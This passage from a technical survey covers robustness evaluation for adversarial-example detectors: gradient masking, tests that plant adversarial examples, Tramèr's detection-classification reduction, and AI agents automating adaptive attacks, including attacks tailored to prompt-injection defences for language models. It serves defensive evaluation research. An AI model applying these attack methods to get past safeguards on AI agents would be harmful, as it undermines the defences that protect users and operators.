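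A detector can mask gradients even if the classifier doesn't. JTLA counts neighbours of each class, and the random-projection detector of Drenkow and colleagues counts votes. Small changes to the image usually don't change these counts, so the score's gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who adds the score to a joint loss gets no useful gradient from it, and the attack behaves like a static one. An "adaptive" attack that gives almost the same results as a static one is therefore a warning sign. To avoid this problem, the attacker could use smoothed counts for the gradient and the real counts to check whether an image evades the detector.

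### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far can show that something has gone wrong, but an attack may pass them and still be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a more direct test. They alter the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then see whether the attack finds it. For each clean image x, they

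1. draw some random images well inside the budget around x, and others at exactly distance ε;
2. run all of them through the original network and record their features just before the last layer;
3. replace the last layer with a new one, trained to put x and the inner images in one class and the images at distance ε in another; and
4. run the original attack on the altered network, starting from x.

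If the new layer doesn't separate the two groups perfectly, the image is skipped. Otherwise, every image at distance ε is an adversarial example for x, because it is within the budget and gets a different label. The earlier layers stay the same, so if they hindered the attack before, they probably still do.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs 95% to pass. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. One of the other two was by Sarkar and colleagues, and the original attack on it scored only 4%. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the evaluation code had let some of the network's internal averages keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100%, and the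 defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1%.

#### How hard should the test be?

If the planted examples are too easy to find, any attack will pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random attack that tries about as many images as the real attack does. If the real attack isn't clearly better, its score is little evidence that it is strong. In one of the two evaluations that passed, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the test missed a flawed attack.

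A tester can make the test harder by moving the new class boundary closer to the planted examples, which leaves fewer adversarial images to find. For one defence, the original PGD attack left the classifier with 32% accuracy, while the stronger FAB attack left it with less than 1%. As the test became harder, PGD's test score fell while FAB's stayed at 100%. Even a good attack may fail if the test is too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random guessing.

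The other evaluation that wrongly passed used a working attack incorrectly. It pushed images away from the label the classifier had chosen instead of away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because the altered network makes no mistakes on clean images.

Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they broke the defences they targeted. One was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the trapdoor detector, which succeeded on every image in their experiments. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust an attack that found no adversarial examples, but it doesn't cast doubt on any that an attack did find.

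#### Two tests for detectors

If the system has a detector, the detector must also not flag the planted example. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and keep sampling images at distance ε until they find ones it doesn't flag. They then train the new last layer as before.

An attack could pass this test by luck, because the designers tuned the detector for a different classification task and it may rarely flag anything in the new one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that gets the wrong label and triggers the detector.

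An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both the regular and the inverted test. If the attack always changes the label and the detector flags 10% of the images the attack finds, it would score about 90% on the regular test but only 10% on the inverted one. The two scores of such an attack should add up to roughly 100% at most. This limit is approximate because the planted examples differ between the tests.

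Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to the original evaluations of three detectors (Odds, the trapdoor detector and one by Yang and colleagues), and none of the evaluations passed both tests. The attack on Yang and colleagues' detector ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a PGD attack that also matched the features of a clean image. The new attack scored 99% and reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

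The test needs adjustment for many unsupervised detectors. Kernel density, I-defender and ADA compare an image with clean images of its predicted class, but the altered network's two classes are artificial and have no such images. One option is to keep giving the detector the original classifier's label. Zimmermann and colleagues expect designers of unusual defences to build their own versions of the test.

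### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

A reader without the code can still ask whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr proves that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, apart from the computation required and a factor of two in the budget, though researchers often assume that detection is easier.

Call a system with a detector robust on a clean image x at distance ε if

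- it accepts x and labels it correctly; and
- for every image within ε of x, it either flags the image or gives it the correct label.

From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the label the system gives it.
2. If not, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.
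3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the original system is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker has changed x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the detector flags x̂, the search in step 2 can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

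d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x. The detector accepted x′, so its label must be correct. The new classifier therefore gives the right label to every image within ε/2 of x. This holds for each image on which the original system is robust, so the new classifier is robust on at least as many images.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two changed bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

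Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can flag any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. An attacked image at distance ε from the clean image gets through with a wrong label only if every image within ε/2 of it has that same label. But the image halfway back to the clean one is within ε/2, and the robust classifier labels it correctly, so the attack fails.

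### Are the published claims plausible?

Suppose a detector's designer reports that a system is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ distance of 8/255. Tramèr's proof implies that there is then a classifier that is 90% accurate under attack at 4/255. The best comparable classifier he found was about 79% accurate, so the designer has in effect claimed a large advance in classification.

Most papers on detectors don't report this kind of accuracy, but a reader can estimate it:

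accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images)

For JTLA on CIFAR-10, this gives 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The true figure could be higher, because the sum may count some images twice. If a paper reports only an AUC, readers can't do this calculation.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, at least one result implied a classifier better than the best he knew of. The table shows some of the detectors discussed earlier:

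| Detector | Data set | Detector's budget, ε | Accuracy the detector's results imply at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | 56% | 10% |
| ADA | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | 75% | 30% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | 81% | 59% |
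| Odds | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | 67% | 54% |

The figure for ADA may be too high because it seems to come from the peak effective success of 25% that ADA's designers reported for informed attackers, without subtracting the 14% of clean images that ADA flagged at that setting. Subtracting them leaves about 61%, still twice the accuracy of the best classifier.

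Results for defences with mathematical guarantees offer some support for the factor of two. A certified detector was provably robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier on 39% at half that distance, 4/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier.

#### What the comparison can't show

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is far too slow to be practical. With a budget of 8/255, step 2 searches within 4/255, so each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can usually take nine values, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Someone could therefore accept a detector's results by arguing that they imply only an impractical classifier, and that nobody has shown such a classifier to be impossible.

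Tramèr says he doesn't know whether unlimited computation would make classifiers more robust. He thinks it probably wouldn't, because current methods seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did and uses the extra computation only when classifying an image. These points make a sudden advance unlikely but don't prove that it can't happen.

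The check also depends on reading detection rates for particular attacks as claims about every attack within the budget. That reading is fair if the designers call their detector robust, but less fair for LID, whose designers mainly wanted to characterise adversarial examples. Some of the budgets are also approximate. The 2.7 for Feinman and colleagues' detector matches the average size of their C&W changes, and some attacks exceeded it.

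Even when the claim made for a detector is implausible, someone still has to produce images that get past the detector to show that it fails. A detector can also fail when the claim is plausible. Odds was one of only two detectors to pass Tramèr's check, yet an earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image if the limit on the attacker is the size of the patch.

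### Can AI systems run the attacks?

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, which is one reason weak evaluations are common. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, language models that write and run code in a loop, can do this work. It includes 51 implementations of image defences from research code and 24 from a self-study course, where they had been rewritten to be easy to analyse. Some of the defences are detectors. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed budget, and it succeeded if the defence's accuracy on them fell below half its accuracy on clean images.

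An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but a much smaller share of the real defences, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 13% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but a larger share of the real defences (11 of 51, or 22%).

The researchers had each agent work in four stages, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the real code:

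| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Make a working PGD attack | 11 |

Many of the failures to break a defence had nothing to do with its robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case, an agent dealt with a missing gradient by writing code that returned the sum of the pixels, which ran without errors but gave the attack no useful direction. An agent's failure to break a detector is therefore weak evidence that the detector is robust.

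In the conference version of the paper, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Models have improved greatly since then, so agents could probably break more now, but no one seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models.

The more recent results concern defences for language models. Many of these try to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025), coding assistants read the code of three such defences and wrote attacks tailored to each, raising attack success rates by up to 50–60%. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences. Five had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks in one set of tests, but automated adaptive attacks regained some success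 against four of those five.

*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent algorithms for attacking language models. Each agent could see earlier methods and their scores, propose a better one, test it and try again, with no human involved. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods, so they were building on human work.

These results weaken the view Tramèr and colleagues expressed in 2020 that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. A weak defence can stop a fixed procedure such as PGD with standard settings, but an agent that reads the defence's code can write a new attack for that defence. However, the agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. The recent successes were also against defences for language models, not detectors of altered images.

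*APEX*, a defence for AI agents released in October 2026, tried AutoDojo's attacks in one of its test settings and found them little better than the original fixed attacks. It leaves that setting out of its adaptive results, on the grounds that the attack put little extra pressure on the defence. This is more careful than counting the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. Running the same attack on a defence already known to be weak would have helped show whether the attack was the problem.
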